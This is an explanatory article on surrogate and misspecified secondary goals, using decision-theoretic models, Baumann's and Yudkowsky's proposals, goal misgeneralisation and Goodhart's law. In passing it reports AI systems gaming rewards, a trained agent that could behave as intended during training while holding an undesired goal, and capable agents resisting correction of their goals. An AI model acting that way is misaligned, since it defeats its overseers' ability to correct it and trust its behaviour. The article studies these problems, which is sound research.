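# Surrogate and misspecified secondary goals: how they change an agent's behaviour and use of resources

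## What a secondary goal is and why an agent might have one

A secondary goal is one that an agent pursues in addition to the goal its principal intends, and that the principal does not value for its own sake. The principal is the person or institution on whose behalf the agent acts, and the agent can be an employee, a negotiator or an AI system. A principal may deliberately give its agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra, harmless goal meant to draw threats away from what the principal cares about. Secondary goals can also arise by accident, when a designer states the objective badly or training leaves an AI system with a tendency nobody intended. Most of the writing on the subject comes from AI safety research, but the reasoning is ordinary decision theory and applies to any agent that trades one goal off against another.

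### Utility, means and ends

Decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To say that an agent "cares" about something means here only that the thing figures in this function. Acts rarely lead to one outcome for certain, so the agent compares them by expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each outcome o by the probability of that outcome given the act A, and adds up the products:

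EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The agent then picks the act with the highest total. This is an account of how to choose well, but people often choose differently.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines that your sister has pneumonia. Her probability of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. If her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Her survival is the final goal. Giving her penicillin is an instrumental goal, which you seek because it helps achieve another goal. The utility function assigns no value to giving the drug itself, so it is valuable only because it makes her more likely to survive. If you came to believe that penicillin would kill her, you would work just as hard to keep it away from her.

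Final goals don't depend on beliefs in this way. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so even a very capable agent could have a final goal as strange as counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

### The combined objective

Suppose the agent deciding about the penicillin also values keeping an unused dose in the medicine cabinet. Let U be the utility of the sister's survival, as before, and let V be 1 if the dose stays in the cabinet and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises U + wV, where the weight w sets how much the secondary goal counts relative to the intended one.

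The agent scores 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 + w for withholding it, where w is the secondary goal's contribution. If w is below 0.6, the agent gives the drug and the secondary goal has no effect. If w is above 0.6, it withholds the drug, and the sister's chance of survival drops from 0.9 to 0.3. At w = 1, withholding the drug raises the agent's score on its own objective from 0.9 to 1.3, while a principal who cares about the sister loses 0.6.

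The harm to measure is that loss in U, which is the U an agent would have secured by pursuing U alone minus the U it secures by pursuing U + wV. The combined score doesn't measure this harm because it counts the full cabinet as a gain. In larger problems, where the agent has money or time to allocate, much of the loss is wasted effort, meaning resources spent on V that would otherwise have served U.

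According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, two utility functions can rank outcomes in the same order and still favour opposite acts, so the sizes of the numbers matter. But the scale is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. The weight w therefore has meaning only once the units of U and V are fixed. If the unused dose scores 10 instead of 1, the tipping point moves from 0.6 to 0.06, although the danger to the sister is the same. So a small w doesn't by itself show that the secondary goal is weak.

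### Alice, Bob and the platinum sphere

Agents generally seem to have a reason not to add secondary goals on purpose. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future self still has them, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. He also lists exceptions, one of which arises when others can see an agent's goals and respond to them. For instance, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let potential partners verify this, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it. Threats could give an agent a similar reason to add a goal, since a threatener chooses his threat according to what he thinks the target cares about.

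The standard example comes from Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. In response, Alice changes her utility function so that she also cares about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Her new objective is U + V, where U is her original utility function and V is the surrogate goal, weighted heavily enough that the sphere matters seriously to her. If Bob learns of the change and believes it, he can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. An original threat is a threat to harm what the principal values, while a surrogate threat would violate only the surrogate goal.

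Alice may still pay. Baumann would like her to respond to threats involving the sphere just as she used to respond to death threats, so only the result of refusing changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that paying Bob lowers U by 10 units and death lowers it by 100. Alice pays nine times in ten, and the tenth time she refuses and Bob carries out his threat. Under death threats, her expected loss in U is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. If Bob threatens the sphere and everything else stays the same, it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The whole reduction comes from the case in which she refuses. She still loses the 9 units to extortion, and Baumann is clear that his proposal does not solve this part of the problem.

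Here the principal is Alice before the change, and the agent is Alice after it. The later Alice finds a finished sphere horrifying, but to the earlier Alice it is a lump of metal. Measuring the loss in U means judging by the earlier Alice's standards.

A surrogate goal should leave an agent's behaviour unchanged when no one makes a threat, which is called non-interference. Alice's surrogate goal, V, meets this requirement because it concerns 42.82 cm platinum spheres, which do not normally occur. As long as nobody threatens her, she has nothing to do about V and can go on pursuing money and survival as before. A surrogate goal of preventing forest fires would fail the requirement badly, because forests also burn when no one is making threats.

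Baumann doubts that people can rewrite their own values like this, and thinks the approach is more realistic for AI systems. He suggests that people's strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books might work as a surrogate goal for the success of a country or a religion, but he calls this example debatable.

### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with reducing suffering, according to the group's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann, whose post coined the term, also credits Oesterheld with raising the idea in conversation. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalised the idea to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of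 them worse off, however they would have bargained before.

Baumann's post won $2,000 in the first round of a prize for work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Scott Garrabrant won first prize in the same round for classifying what goes wrong when somebody optimises a proxy instead of the actual goal (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*). The round rewarded work on both surrogate and misspecified goals, though neither entry seems to have been a response to the other.

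Yudkowsky reached a very similar device independently, starting from a different worry. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) considers a powerful AI that contains an exact statement of human values and therefore, by implication, a description of the worst things that could happen to us. If the sign of its utility function were reversed, the AI would aim at those things. An extortionist could also use the description to choose the most effective threat. A seemingly obvious patch is to add a term W to the utility function, according to which the worst possible event is the existence of a piece of paper showing the SHA256 hash of "Nopenopenope" (a fixed-length code computed from that text) plus 17. If a cosmic ray then flipped the sign, the AI would tile the universe with these pieces of paper, and everyone would die, but nobody would suffer a fate worse than death. An extortionist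 would threaten to write the string instead of threatening such a fate.

He writes V for true human values, W for the addition and U for the sum, so his W corresponds to the V in U + wV above. He brought up W mainly to reject it, because he expected the AI to have reason to delete the term from its successor's goals. Baumann accepts that this difficulty is real but does not think it is insurmountable.

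### Secondary goals that nobody chose

An agent might come to value an unused dose of penicillin, silly as that is, because of aeasily made mistake in its reward. A hospital that worries about waste could penalise its ordering system for every dose that leaves the cabinet, since using fewer doses usually means wasting less. If the penalty is too high, the system will sacrifice patients' treatment to keep the cabinet full. Researchers call it specification gaming when an AI system exploits a poorly chosen reward in this way. Penalties for side effects, which lower an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings, can go wrong in a similar way.

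Even when a designer replaces the whole objective with a badly chosen proxy, the result can be written as the original objective plus a secondary goal. If she writes U\* where she meant U, then U\* = U + (U\* − U), which is the combined objective with w = 1 and the error, U\* − U, as V. If she forgot one of her concerns, V is a term that exactly cancels that concern. Writing the proxy this way doesn't explain why she made the mistake, but it allows the loss in U to serve as the measure for wrong proxies as well as for misplaced penalties.

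Training can also produce a secondary goal by accident, even when the designer's reward is correct. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not. In their main example, a blue agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, while a red expert did so correctly in the same space. The blue agent learned to follow the expert because doing so earned reward. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The blue agent followed it too, even though it could observe the negative reward it was accumulating.

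During training, following was a good means to the intended goal. An agent that followed only as a means would have stopped when following no longer worked, as you would stop taking the penicillin if you learned it was poison. The blue agent kept following. Calling this a "goal" is an interpretation of its behaviour, and a rigid habit would look much the same from outside. In either case, the agent puts effort into following and does worse by U.

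Shah and colleagues saw a milder version in Gopher, a language model, after giving it ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown quantities to ask about. When a new problem had no unknowns, Gopher still asked the user at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. This is only briefly irritating for the user. People who train these systems still worry about both accidental routes. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists misspecified rewards and shifts in a model's inputs among the ways alignment to intended goals can break down.

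### What deliberate and accidental goals have in common, and where they part

An agent maximising U + wV makes the same trade-offs between U and V whether a principal added V after long reflection or a programmer introduced it by mistyping a penalty. Bostrom's argument about preserving final goals also applies to V, so a capable agent may resist attempts to correct it. Anyone who can affect V can use it to put pressure on the agent. For example, a thief who threatens to empty the medicine cabinet could win concessions from the hospital's system that are unrelated to any patient's health.

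A principal would always want an accidental goal to have zero weight, but a surrogate goal needs some weight because the agent has to take threats against it seriously. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) use preventing the burning of money as the surrogate goal. A rival might threaten to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business owner leaves the local market. If the owner's agent cares just as much about preventing the rival from burning $100, the rival can threaten that instead, at the same cost. When no one is making threats, the surrogate goal should not affect the agent's behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an agent whose surrogate goal acts like an accidental one, so that it wastes resources campaigning against art installations in which someone burns banknotes.

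Whether it is good for an agent to start ignoring a secondary goal it finds pointless therefore depends on why it has the goal. If the goal got in by accident, ignoring it fixes a fault, but if it was a surrogate goal, ignoring it removes the agent's protection, because threats against the surrogate no longer work and the threatener has every reason to return to the original threat. Oesterheld and colleagues take this possibility seriously for language models. A model that knows it faces only a surrogate threat might be less inclined to give in, since the user won't suffer any real harm.

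Surrogate and accidental goals also differ in who knows about them. Alice has to advertise her dislike of the sphere, because Bob threatens what he believes she cares about. The designers of a system with an accidental goal may not know the goal exists. Shah and colleagues point out that if a system with an undesired goal knows its designers would penalise the wrong behaviour, it can act in training exactly like the system they intended to build.

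Designers can also choose a secondary goal deliberately but accidentally give the agent a somewhat different one. While developing their prompts, Oesterheld and colleagues noticed that some models took "burning money" as a figure of speech for wasting it. These models gave in to some threats that didn't matter even under the surrogate goal, and the researchers had to rewrite the prompt to specify literal burning.

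## How an agent divides its effort between two goals

The agent with the penicillin could choose between only two acts. Most agents can divide a resource, such as money, working hours or computing time, and the principal then loses whatever share the agent spends on a secondary goal. The size of that share depends on more than the weight w.

### The allocation rule

Suppose an agent has a budget R. It spends x on the intended goal U and y on the secondary goal V, with x + y = R, and it picks the split that makes U(x) + wV(y) as large as possible. If one more unit would add 3 to the total through U and only 2 through V, the agent gains by moving a unit from V to U, so it hasn't yet found the best split. It has no reason to move anything once the last unit yields the same on both sides:

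U′(x) = w · V′(y)

The prime stands for the marginal yield, the amount one more unit adds. The one exception is when even the first unit spent on V would add less than the last unit spent on U, in which case the agent spends nothing on V.

When returns are linear, each unit of budget adds as much as the one before, so the agent spends everything on one goal. Suppose each unit adds either 1 to U or 1 to V. At w = 0.99 the agent spends its whole budget on U and the secondary goal does no harm, but at w = 1.01 it spends everything on V and the principal gets nothing.

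With diminishing returns, the agent splits its effort between the two goals. Let U = √x and V = √y, with 100 units to spend. The rule then gives y = w²x. At w = 0.1 the agent spends about one unit on V, at w = 0.5 it spends 20, and at w = 1.01 it spends about 50 rather than all 100. At w = 0.5 the agent diverts 20% of its effort, but the principal loses only about 11% of U, which falls from 10 to 8.9, because the diverted units would have added the least to U.

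### A worked example

Many secondary goals are about preventing something, like Alice's platinum sphere. The numbers that follow are invented, purely as an illustration. An agent has 100 units, and each unit it spends on U adds 1 to U. It also disvalues some event, which would lower its combined objective by D. The weight is already inside D, so doubling w doubles D. If the agent does nothing, the event happens with probability p0. If it spends y units on prevention, the probability drops to p0·exp(−y/5), which means that every 3.5 units halve whatever risk remains. Call this steady prevention. The agent maximises

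(100 − y) − D·p0·exp(−y/5)

One more unit of prevention costs 1 in U and cuts the expected loss by (D·p0/5)·exp(−y/5). Setting these equal and solving for y gives

y = 5·ln(D·p0/5)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If D·p0 is 5 or less, even the first unit isn't worth its cost, and the agent spends nothing. Only the product D·p0 matters, which is the expected loss if the agent ignores the event. An event with D = 1,000 that is certain to happen attracts the same spending as one with D = 1,000,000 and a probability of one in a thousand.

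Now suppose the event is harder to prevent, and y units cut its probability to p0/(1 + y). The first unit halves the risk, and each further halving takes twice as many units as the one before. Under this assumption, which we can call fading prevention, the best y is √(D·p0) − 1, or zero if D·p0 is 1 or less.

| Expected loss if ignored (D·p0) | Units spent with steady prevention | Units spent with fading prevention |
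|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 26.5 | 30.6 |
| 10,000 | 38.0 | 99.0 |

Since each unit was worth 1 to U, these figures are also the principal's loss. With steady prevention, a tenfold rise in D·p0 adds only 11.5 units once the agent has started spending, and D·p0 would have to reach about 2.4 billion to leave nothing for U. With fading prevention, it would have to reach only about 10,200. So at D·p0 = 10,000, an agent with the same weight and background risk leaves its principal 62 units of value if prevention is steady, but 1 if it fades.

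An agent can use a lot of resources on preventing an event if it can always make the event slightly less likely but can never rule it out with little effort. Less effective prevention doesn't always mean more waste, because an agent that can't affect the event at all has no reason to spend anything on it. For example, an agent that dislikes rain but can't influence the weather can get on with its job. Perfect prevention can also be harmless. Suppose the only measure is a lock that takes 2 units of resources and rules the event out completely. The agent installs the lock if D·p0 is above 2 and then has nothing more to do about V, even if D is in the trillions.

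### The same problem in computer security

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) applies this calculation to a firm protecting its data. The firm spends on security until another dollar saves only a dollar of expected loss. If the background probability is fixed and below 1, steady and fading prevention are special cases of the two families of functions the paper analyses.

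*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the rule to an imaginary maker of household appliances that sets its security spending in steps of $1 million. One of its databases is worth $100 million and has a 20% chance of a breach, and spending z million dollars cuts that chance to 0.2/(1 + z). The first million cuts expected losses by $10 million, the second by $3.3 million, the third by $1.7 million and the fourth by $1 million. A fifth would save less than it cost, so the firm spends $4 million.

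Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families, the best spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. For fading prevention, the limit is 25%. The agent above also stays within these limits. With steady prevention, it reaches 37% when D·p0 is 13.6 and it spends 5 units. Later researchers extended the 37% limit to many other functions, but also found functions for which the best spending exceeds it.

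The limit is reassuring to a firm because its owners want to avoid the loss. It is much less reassuring to a principal who never minded the event, because if the expected loss is large enough, 37% of it is more than the agent's whole budget. At D·p0 = 10,000, the limit is about 3,700 units and the agent has 100. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because a firm facing ruin wouldn't value a gamble at its average payoff in money. That restriction doesn't apply to the agent here, because D is already in units of utility and an expected-utility maximiser values a gamble at its average utility.

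They also found that a likelier event doesn't always attract more spending. In one of their families of models, information that is already very exposed becomes extremely expensive to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000 and a particular assumption about how productive security spending is, the firm spends nothing if the chance that an attack succeeds is below about 10% or above about 70%. For example, so many people could leak the news that a firm wants to sell a business unit that watching them all isn't worth the money. An accidental goal of preventing something nearly inevitable may therefore use less of a principal's resources than a goal of preventing something that may or may not happen.

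Prevention can also come in fixed packages. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) models a planned Japanese scheme that will give companies three to five stars for their security. A public rating may deter attackers before they choose a target, but a company that spends slightly too little to earn a star gets none of this deterrence. Companies therefore have to compare whole packages, and the paper's simulations suggest that generous subsidies for the three-star package can keep them from moving beyond it. When an agent with two goals faces such packages, its behaviour can change abruptly, somewhat as it does with linear returns. A designer could raise w several times without changing the agent's behaviour, then raise it once more and see the agent adopt an entire package.

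### Yudkowsky's condition on the weight

Nobody would make Yudkowsky's piece of paper by accident, so p0 is close to zero and the agent has almost nothing to prevent. But he expects the agent to remove the goal, because the goal would be the only reason anyone would ever make the paper. He therefore considers a second version, with an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway in the history of the universe. This raises p0 to about 1. He adds that the event should be easy to prevent, and that the goal's weight must be low enough for the agent to make only a small effort to prevent it instead of neglecting human values.

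In the worked example, with p0 = 1 and steady prevention, the agent spends less than 5 of its 100 units only if D is below 13.6. But the agent is supposed to consider the event worse than anything an extortionist could do to people. If the worst such catastrophe rates 1,000,000 on the same scale, D has to be higher than that. At D = 1,000,000 the agent already spends 61 units with steady prevention and all 100 with fading prevention. A designer can't solve this by lowering D, because the extortionist would then target people again.

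The remaining option is to choose an event that is easy to prevent. If a lock for 2 units stops the event, the agent spends 2 units however much weight it gives to preventing the event, and Yudkowsky's condition holds. But the same lock might also stop the extortionist, who would then have to threaten something else. The event would have to be easy to prevent when it arises naturally and hard to prevent when somebody is determined to cause it. Such an event may be possible, but Yudkowsky doesn't name one. For early systems, he prefers a different solution, which is never to give them a full description of human values.

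Baumann keeps the weight high and makes the event rare. If D is 1,000,000 and prevention is steady, the agent spends nothing on preventing platinum spheres as long as the chance of a 42.82 cm one appearing, p0, is below five in a million. He suggests making the target rarer still by specifying a temperature or a complicated irregular shape. This protects U only while p0 stays that low, and p0 includes the chance that people make the object on purpose as well as the chance that it forms by natural accident.

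Baumann also describes a dormant version, in which the agent disvalues spheres only if somebody creates them as the result of a threat. Ordinary spheres then add nothing to the expected loss, however common they are. The agent must be able to recognise threats and distinguish them from offers of mutually beneficial trade, which Baumann expects to be quite difficult. If it mistakes hard bargaining for a threat, it could start devoting resources to V.

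Another of his suggestions has the opposite effect. He would let the disvalue grow without limit as the sphere gets larger, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes makes a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. D then has no maximum. The expected loss becomes a sum over all possible sizes, and it stays small only if the probability of a sphere falls faster with size than its disvalue rises. A designer who checked only the probability of the smallest sphere could underestimate the expected loss.

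An agent that never puts any resources into V gives others little evidence that it cares about V. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann therefore allows that putting some resources into V might be worthwhile to make the goal credible.

### Would the worst outcome take over?

A sceptic in an online discussion of surrogate goals asked why an agent wouldn't put all its effort into preventing its worst outcome, even if that outcome is something trivial like a particular stack of boxes on a table. The sceptic argued that someone would surely stack the boxes out of curiosity, and that the agent might even accept a much worse future for everybody in exchange for a guarantee that nobody would.

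This objection is partly confused. An expected-utility maximiser weighs each outcome by its probability, rather than dealing with the worst outcome first. If D is 1,000,000 and the chance of the boxes is one in a billion, the expected loss is 0.001 and the agent ignores it.

The joker is a serious problem, though, because he raises p0. If stacking boxes takes no effort, a 1% chance that somebody will do it seems a modest estimate, and with D at 1,000,000 that makes the expected loss 10,000. To prevent it, the agent would have to watch everyone who owns boxes. It would stop the easiest culprits first, and the rest would be steadily harder to stop. This looks more like fading prevention than steady prevention, and the agent could spend 99 of its 100 units on boxes.

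The objection seems right about any surrogate goal that people can violate at little expense. The obvious fix is to choose an event that costs a threatener nearly as much as the harm it replaces, such as burning an equal sum of money. Few people will burn large sums as a joke, but some will burn money for other reasons, and then the agent's spending again depends on how often they do it and how easily the agent can stop them.

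### Finite targets and residual doubt

Bostrom explains why an agent with a finite goal, such as making 32 paperclips, might not stop after reaching it. The agent can't be completely certain that it made 32 paperclips and that all of them meet the specifications, so it can use spare resources to count them repeatedly. Each test adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

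This happens because an agent that values success at 1 and failure at 0 has an expected utility equal to its probability of success, which can always rise a little closer to 1. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates this with the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron in *Fantasia*. A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will keep fetching water if it has nothing else to do, in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. Under the allocation rule, another bucket brings a tiny benefit and gives up nothing, so the broom never reaches the point where the benefit equals what it gives up.

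Both stories depend on the agent giving up nothing when it keeps checking. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book, shows this in its version with ten paperclips, where the alternative to further checking is to do nothing. An agent that also pursues U usually has something better to do. Suppose the 32 paperclips are the secondary goal, failing to make them would lose the agent 1,000, and there is a 1% chance it miscounted. The expected loss, D·p0, is then 10. If checking removes doubt at the steady rate, the agent spends 3.5 units on it and then returns to U.

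The division of effort changes if U is also a finite target. Suppose the chance of failing at each goal starts at 1 and falls at the steady rate, and failure at V counts only a hundredth as much as failure at U. An agent with 100 units then spends 61.5 of them on U and 38.5 on V. It spends so much on V, despite the low weight, because it soon becomes so sure of achieving U that another unit hardly helps there. For the same reason, the principal loses almost nothing, as her chance of failure rises from about two in a billion to about five in a million.

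That is fine if U covers everything the designer wants. But a designer who writes down a finite target has often left something out, perhaps that she would like the spare units back. Mickey's broom had this fault too. Its score depended only on the cauldron, and Soares points out that Mickey cared about many other things. One possible remedy is satisficing, or settling for a good enough result. The agent in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, for example, settles for 90% confidence in ten paperclips.

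### Lexical priority

In all the cases so far, the agent would give up some V for enough U. An agent that gives V lexical priority would not give up any V, however much U it gained. It would choose whatever was best for V, even by the slightest margin, and use U only to break ties, much as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. A designer could create such an agent unintentionally by writing "never let this happen" as an absolute rule.

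Giving one goal absolute priority over another causes trouble when the agent is uncertain, which is nearly always. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers the view that one kind of reason outweighs any quantity of some lesser good, and asks how likely that reason must be to apply before it takes priority. One answer is that any probability above zero is enough. His example is a donor who thinks a great work of art is worth more than any amount of help for the poor. Anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training and money, so the search for one could absorb every charitable donation.

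An agent that gives V this kind of priority also puts V first when spending its budget. With steady prevention, the hundredth unit still reduces the risk by a minute amount, so the agent spends all 100 units on V, even if p0 is one in a billion. Baumann's rare sphere would no longer leave the agent free to pursue its other goals, since a rare event is still possible. U would affect only choices between acts that were exactly equally good for V, and there are hardly any such acts.

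Huemer's donor could instead give art priority only when a donation is guaranteed to produce a masterpiece. No donation is, so art would never take priority. An agent that treated V this way would waste nothing, but V would be useless as a surrogate goal. Alice can't be completely certain that Bob will make the sphere, so she would always be willing to ignore his threat for enough money.

A threshold between zero and certainty makes the agent's decision depend on how it groups its choices. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 and two struggling artists who need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold, so neither gift is justified on its own. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is above it, so the two gifts together take priority over any amount of help for the poor. Similarly, an agent with a 1% threshold could dismiss two 0.6% risks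 to V if it considered them one at a time, but be willing to spend its entire budget if it considered them together.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations despite these problems. The question matters to moral philosophers because many people believe that some things should never be traded for trivial pleasures. It matters much less to the designer of a surrogate goal, because a large but finite D is enough to make the agent take a credible threat seriously and still allows spending to fall to zero when the event is sufficiently unlikely.

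## How much a wrong objective can cost the intended goal

How much effort an agent wastes on a secondary goal depends on details that its designer may not know, such as how easily the agent can prevent an event. If she mistakenly added something to the objective, she can still work out an upper limit on the loss without these details, but if she left something out, that limit may be too high to be useful.

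### A ceiling for added terms

Let a\* be the act that maximises U + wV, and let b be the act that maximises U alone. Since a\* is the best act by the combined objective, b can't score higher on it:

U(a\*) + wV(a\*) ≥ U(b) + wV(b)

Rearranging gives

U(b) − U(a\*) ≤ w[V(a\*) − V(b)]

The left side is the principal's loss. The difference in brackets can't exceed the range of V (its highest possible value minus its lowest), so the loss is at most the weight times that range. The agent gives up U only to gain more V, and the amount of V it can gain is limited.

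In the penicillin example V runs from 0 to 1, so at w = 0.1 the sister's chance of survival falls by at most 0.1, whatever ways the agent finds to keep the cabinet full. The loss can come very close to the ceiling. When the agent had linear returns and w = 1.01, its principal lost all 100 units of U, and the ceiling was 101.

The same inequality applies to an objective that is slightly wrong everywhere. If a designer's version of U is never off by more than 0.05 in either direction, the error has a range of at most 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.1. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves a similar bound for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The bound grows with the reward model's largest error, which may be much larger than its average error. Even one greatly overrated answer matters, because a search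 for the highest score may find it.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every method of learning a reward, there are cases in which misspecification causes part of the loss and collecting more data doesn't reduce that part.

The upper limit on the loss is reassuring when the weight and the range are both small. But a surrogate goal has to matter to the agent as much as the threats it replaces, so the limit can be too high to be useful. If the agent with 100 units to spend disvalues an event at D = 1,000,000, the limit is a million units, even though the principal had only 100 to lose.

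The inequality with the brackets is more useful when the goal is to prevent an event. The difference in brackets is then the amount by which the agent lowers the event's probability, which can't exceed the background probability p0. The principal therefore loses at most D·p0, whatever method of prevention the agent uses. If D is 1,000,000 and p0 is one in ten million, the loss is at most 0.1 units. This supports Baumann's choice of a very rare event.

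### Leaving something out

An omission fits the same formula, with w = 1 and V cancelling the missing concern, so the ceiling on the loss is the range of whatever the designer left out. That range is enormous if she left out people's health. An agent with an added goal still counts every loss of U, so it stops pursuing V when further gains would reduce U too much. But an agent whose objective omits health will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain elsewhere.

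Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective becomes disastrous. In their model, the principal values L features of the world and always prefers more of each, but the agent's reward covers only J of them (J < L). Limited resources force trade-offs among the features, and each feature has a minimum value. If the agent's optimisation converges, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum, because the agent could lower any omitted feature still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward covers.

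Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and none of the four can fall below zero. The system ends up with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. That is worse than where many platforms would have started, but the loss is limited.

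For the loss to become arbitrarily large, two conditions have to hold. First, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it must be compact, which here means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted feature must have a sufficiently low minimum value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under the first condition, for any level of utility, a low enough minimum guarantees that the agent ends up below that level, whichever J features the designer picked and whatever algorithm the agent uses.

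An invented example shows what each condition does. Suppose the reward includes feature x but omits feature y, x + y can be at most 0, and utility is −exp(−x) − exp(−y). At x = −1 and y = 1, utility is about −3.1. The agent moves resources from y to x, and after one unit both features are at 0 and utility reaches its maximum of −2. But the agent keeps going. After six units, x is 5, y is −5 and utility is about −148, and after eleven units utility is about −22,000. If y could not fall below 0, the agent would have stopped at the maximum. And if utility were simply x + y, the agent could shift resources forever without lowering utility, because each unit of x gained would make up for the unit of y lost.

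The theorem covers the common situation in which people value each extra unit of a thing less the more they have, provided that the omitted things can get bad enough. It therefore doesn't show that every omission is a catastrophe. How bad the omitted things can get is an empirical question that the model doesn't settle.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work, assuming that utility and the resource constraint are suitably curved. If the agent keeps every omitted feature at exactly its original value, any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a gain in U. This is difficult because the agent must leave many features unchanged that nobody has written down.

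A designer could instead revise the reward regularly. In the worst case this doesn't help, because an agent might ruin an omitted feature for a negligible gain before she can react, so her only safe choice is to switch it off at once. She does better with an efficient agent, one that lowers an omitted feature only to free resources for the features in its reward. She can then reward the J features that currently give her the most utility per unit of resources, and replace them as her priorities shift. Each round improves U, as long as the agent changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up and doesn't obstruct the revisions. This stops working once the J + 1 most valuable features are all worth the same to her. She can reach the optimum by combining both remedies, so that in each round the reward covers her most and least valuable features while the agent holds everything else fixed.

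### Goodhart's law and the tails of the error

In these results, the agent's error is a fixed gap that it exploits without limit, but many errors are closer to noise. For example, a reward model trained on people's ratings will overrate some answers and underrate others. For errors like these, we need to know how U changes on average as selection becomes stricter.

People usually discuss this as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote both versions and distinguish a weak law, under which optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong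 law, under which it is harmful.

Suppose every option has a true value U and an error V, and the agent sees only the score U + V. Whether an option with an extremely high score is extremely good or extremely overrated depends on the tails of the distributions of U and V, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls off. A tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Normal distributions have light tails, while power laws, which often describe wealth or city sizes, have heavy ones.

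Suppose an option's score is U, its value under the intended goal, plus an independent error. U is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error has variance 3. If the error is also normal, the expected U of an option is a quarter of its score, so it is 1 at a score of 4, 2.5 at 10 and 25 at 100. If the error instead has a heavy tail with the same variance (a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), the expected U is still about 1 at a score of 4, but only 0.4 at 10 and 0.04 at 100. This is because an option that scores 100 is now almost certainly an ordinary option with a huge error.

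Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for an agent that accepts only options above a threshold score. If U has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of U, the expected U grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and U has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected U falls back to the average of all options, which is no better than choosing at random. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

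Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, but subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. This safeguard can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. If training raises the total probability of answers scoring above some very high threshold t to c/t, the average reward rises by roughly c, because each such answer is worth at least t. As t grows, the divergence shrinks towards zero, because heavy tails mean that such answers weren't all that rare to begin with. The model can therefore reach as high an average reward as you like with almost no penalty, while its answers are no better than before.

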